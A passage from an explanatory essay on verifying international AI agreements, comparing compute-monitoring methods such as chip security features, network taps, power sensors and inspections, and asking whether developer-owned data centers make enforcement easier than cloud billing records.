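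Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The agreement would also have to restrict research into better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a cluster small enough to avoid registration could eventually train a dangerous model.

### Checking what the chips are doing

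Inspectors visiting a data center can count its chips, but they can't see whether the chips are being used to train a model or to answer users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two parts. Inspectors would have to check what companies declare about their large-scale computing, and also check that no one is doing large-scale computing in secret. Both the owners and the users of large clusters would make declarations, so a developer would be covered whether it rented or bought its capacity.

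The study describes six ways to check the declarations, each of which could in principle work without the others.

| Method | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what the chips run, for confidential checks | Some chips may be too insecure and need replacing |
| Network taps | Copy data passing between chips | Inspectors need better ways to match the data to a declared job |
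| Power and other sensors | Compare the chips' activity with the declared total | Separate trusted computers would have to rerun parts of jobs |
| Whistleblower programs | Reward and protect staff who report violations | They depend on someone coming forward |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | People can lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Look for secret sites and activity | Other countries may not trust the findings |

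Governments could start with the last three, which need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could evade the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Cheating is only as hard as getting past the weakest part of the system, so perfect monitoring of declared sites would not help if a country could hide an undeclared one.

Some newer proposals would monitor a whole site instead of each chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would sit between a data center and the outside world and record traffic in both directions for later checks. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The design is only schematic, so governments can't rely on it yet.

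Ordinary inspection is much closer to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) analyzes ways to verify that large amounts of compute comply with an agreement, but assesses only their technical feasibility. A company's lawyers or a national government could still keep inspectors out of a site where the technology would work.

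### Does integration make enforcement easier?

Developers' own sites might be easier to supervise than a cloud because they are few, large and hard to hide. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence services can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest of the five Fluidstack sites could hold more than 20 times that many.

But these sites are visible because of their size, whoever owns them. Oracle's chips at Abilene and Amazon's in Indiana would be just as hard to hide if OpenAI and Anthropic owned them. Direct leasing may even increase the number of places to inspect. Anthropic signed more than a dozen preliminary leases for a little over 1 gigawatt in total, about as much as the Abilene campus alone.

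A more convincing advantage is that the site has only one user. In a shared cloud, inspectors might see the data of hundreds of unrelated customers and would have to separate one customer's jobs from another's. At a dedicated site, they would deal with one developer, and most of the traffic through the outside connection would belong to it. A developer could provide the same advantage by renting a whole cluster from Oracle or Amazon, without owning or directly leasing the site.

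Staffing would not be a serious obstacle at the largest sites either. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Two inspectors at each of 100 large AI sites would be 200 people. It would be harder to train them to recognize a disguised training run and to give them equipment that could detect one.

Inspectors also couldn't do everything a cloud company can. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider could help an international inspector work out who was responsible for a violation. If the provider reported the violation, suspicion would fall on the customer, but if it should have noticed and stayed silent, it might be complicit. When the developer runs the machines itself, it is easier to say which company is at fault. But there is no separate provider to report the violation, and the inspector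 still has to find out whether the host government knew.

The larger loss is that no separate company can refuse service when the developer won't cooperate. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, so a government may not need a cloud company to stop a developer that follows the law. If a developer ignored an order to stop training on its own machines, the government would have to seize the site or cut its power. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors require that chips stay off if nobody could verify their use. They also propose building remote shutdown features into the chips. Baker and colleagues warn that such features could be abused and suggest requiring several parties to approve their use.

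A government with inspectors on site could probably supervise a dedicated developer-run cluster better than it can a cloud through billing records. The United States has no such inspectors for AI data centers, so nothing currently replaces the cloud company's records when a developer moves its training to its own machines. At a new site such as OpenAI's Ohio campus, builders could install network taps and power sensors for monitoring more easily before the first part opens than after the developer moves in.
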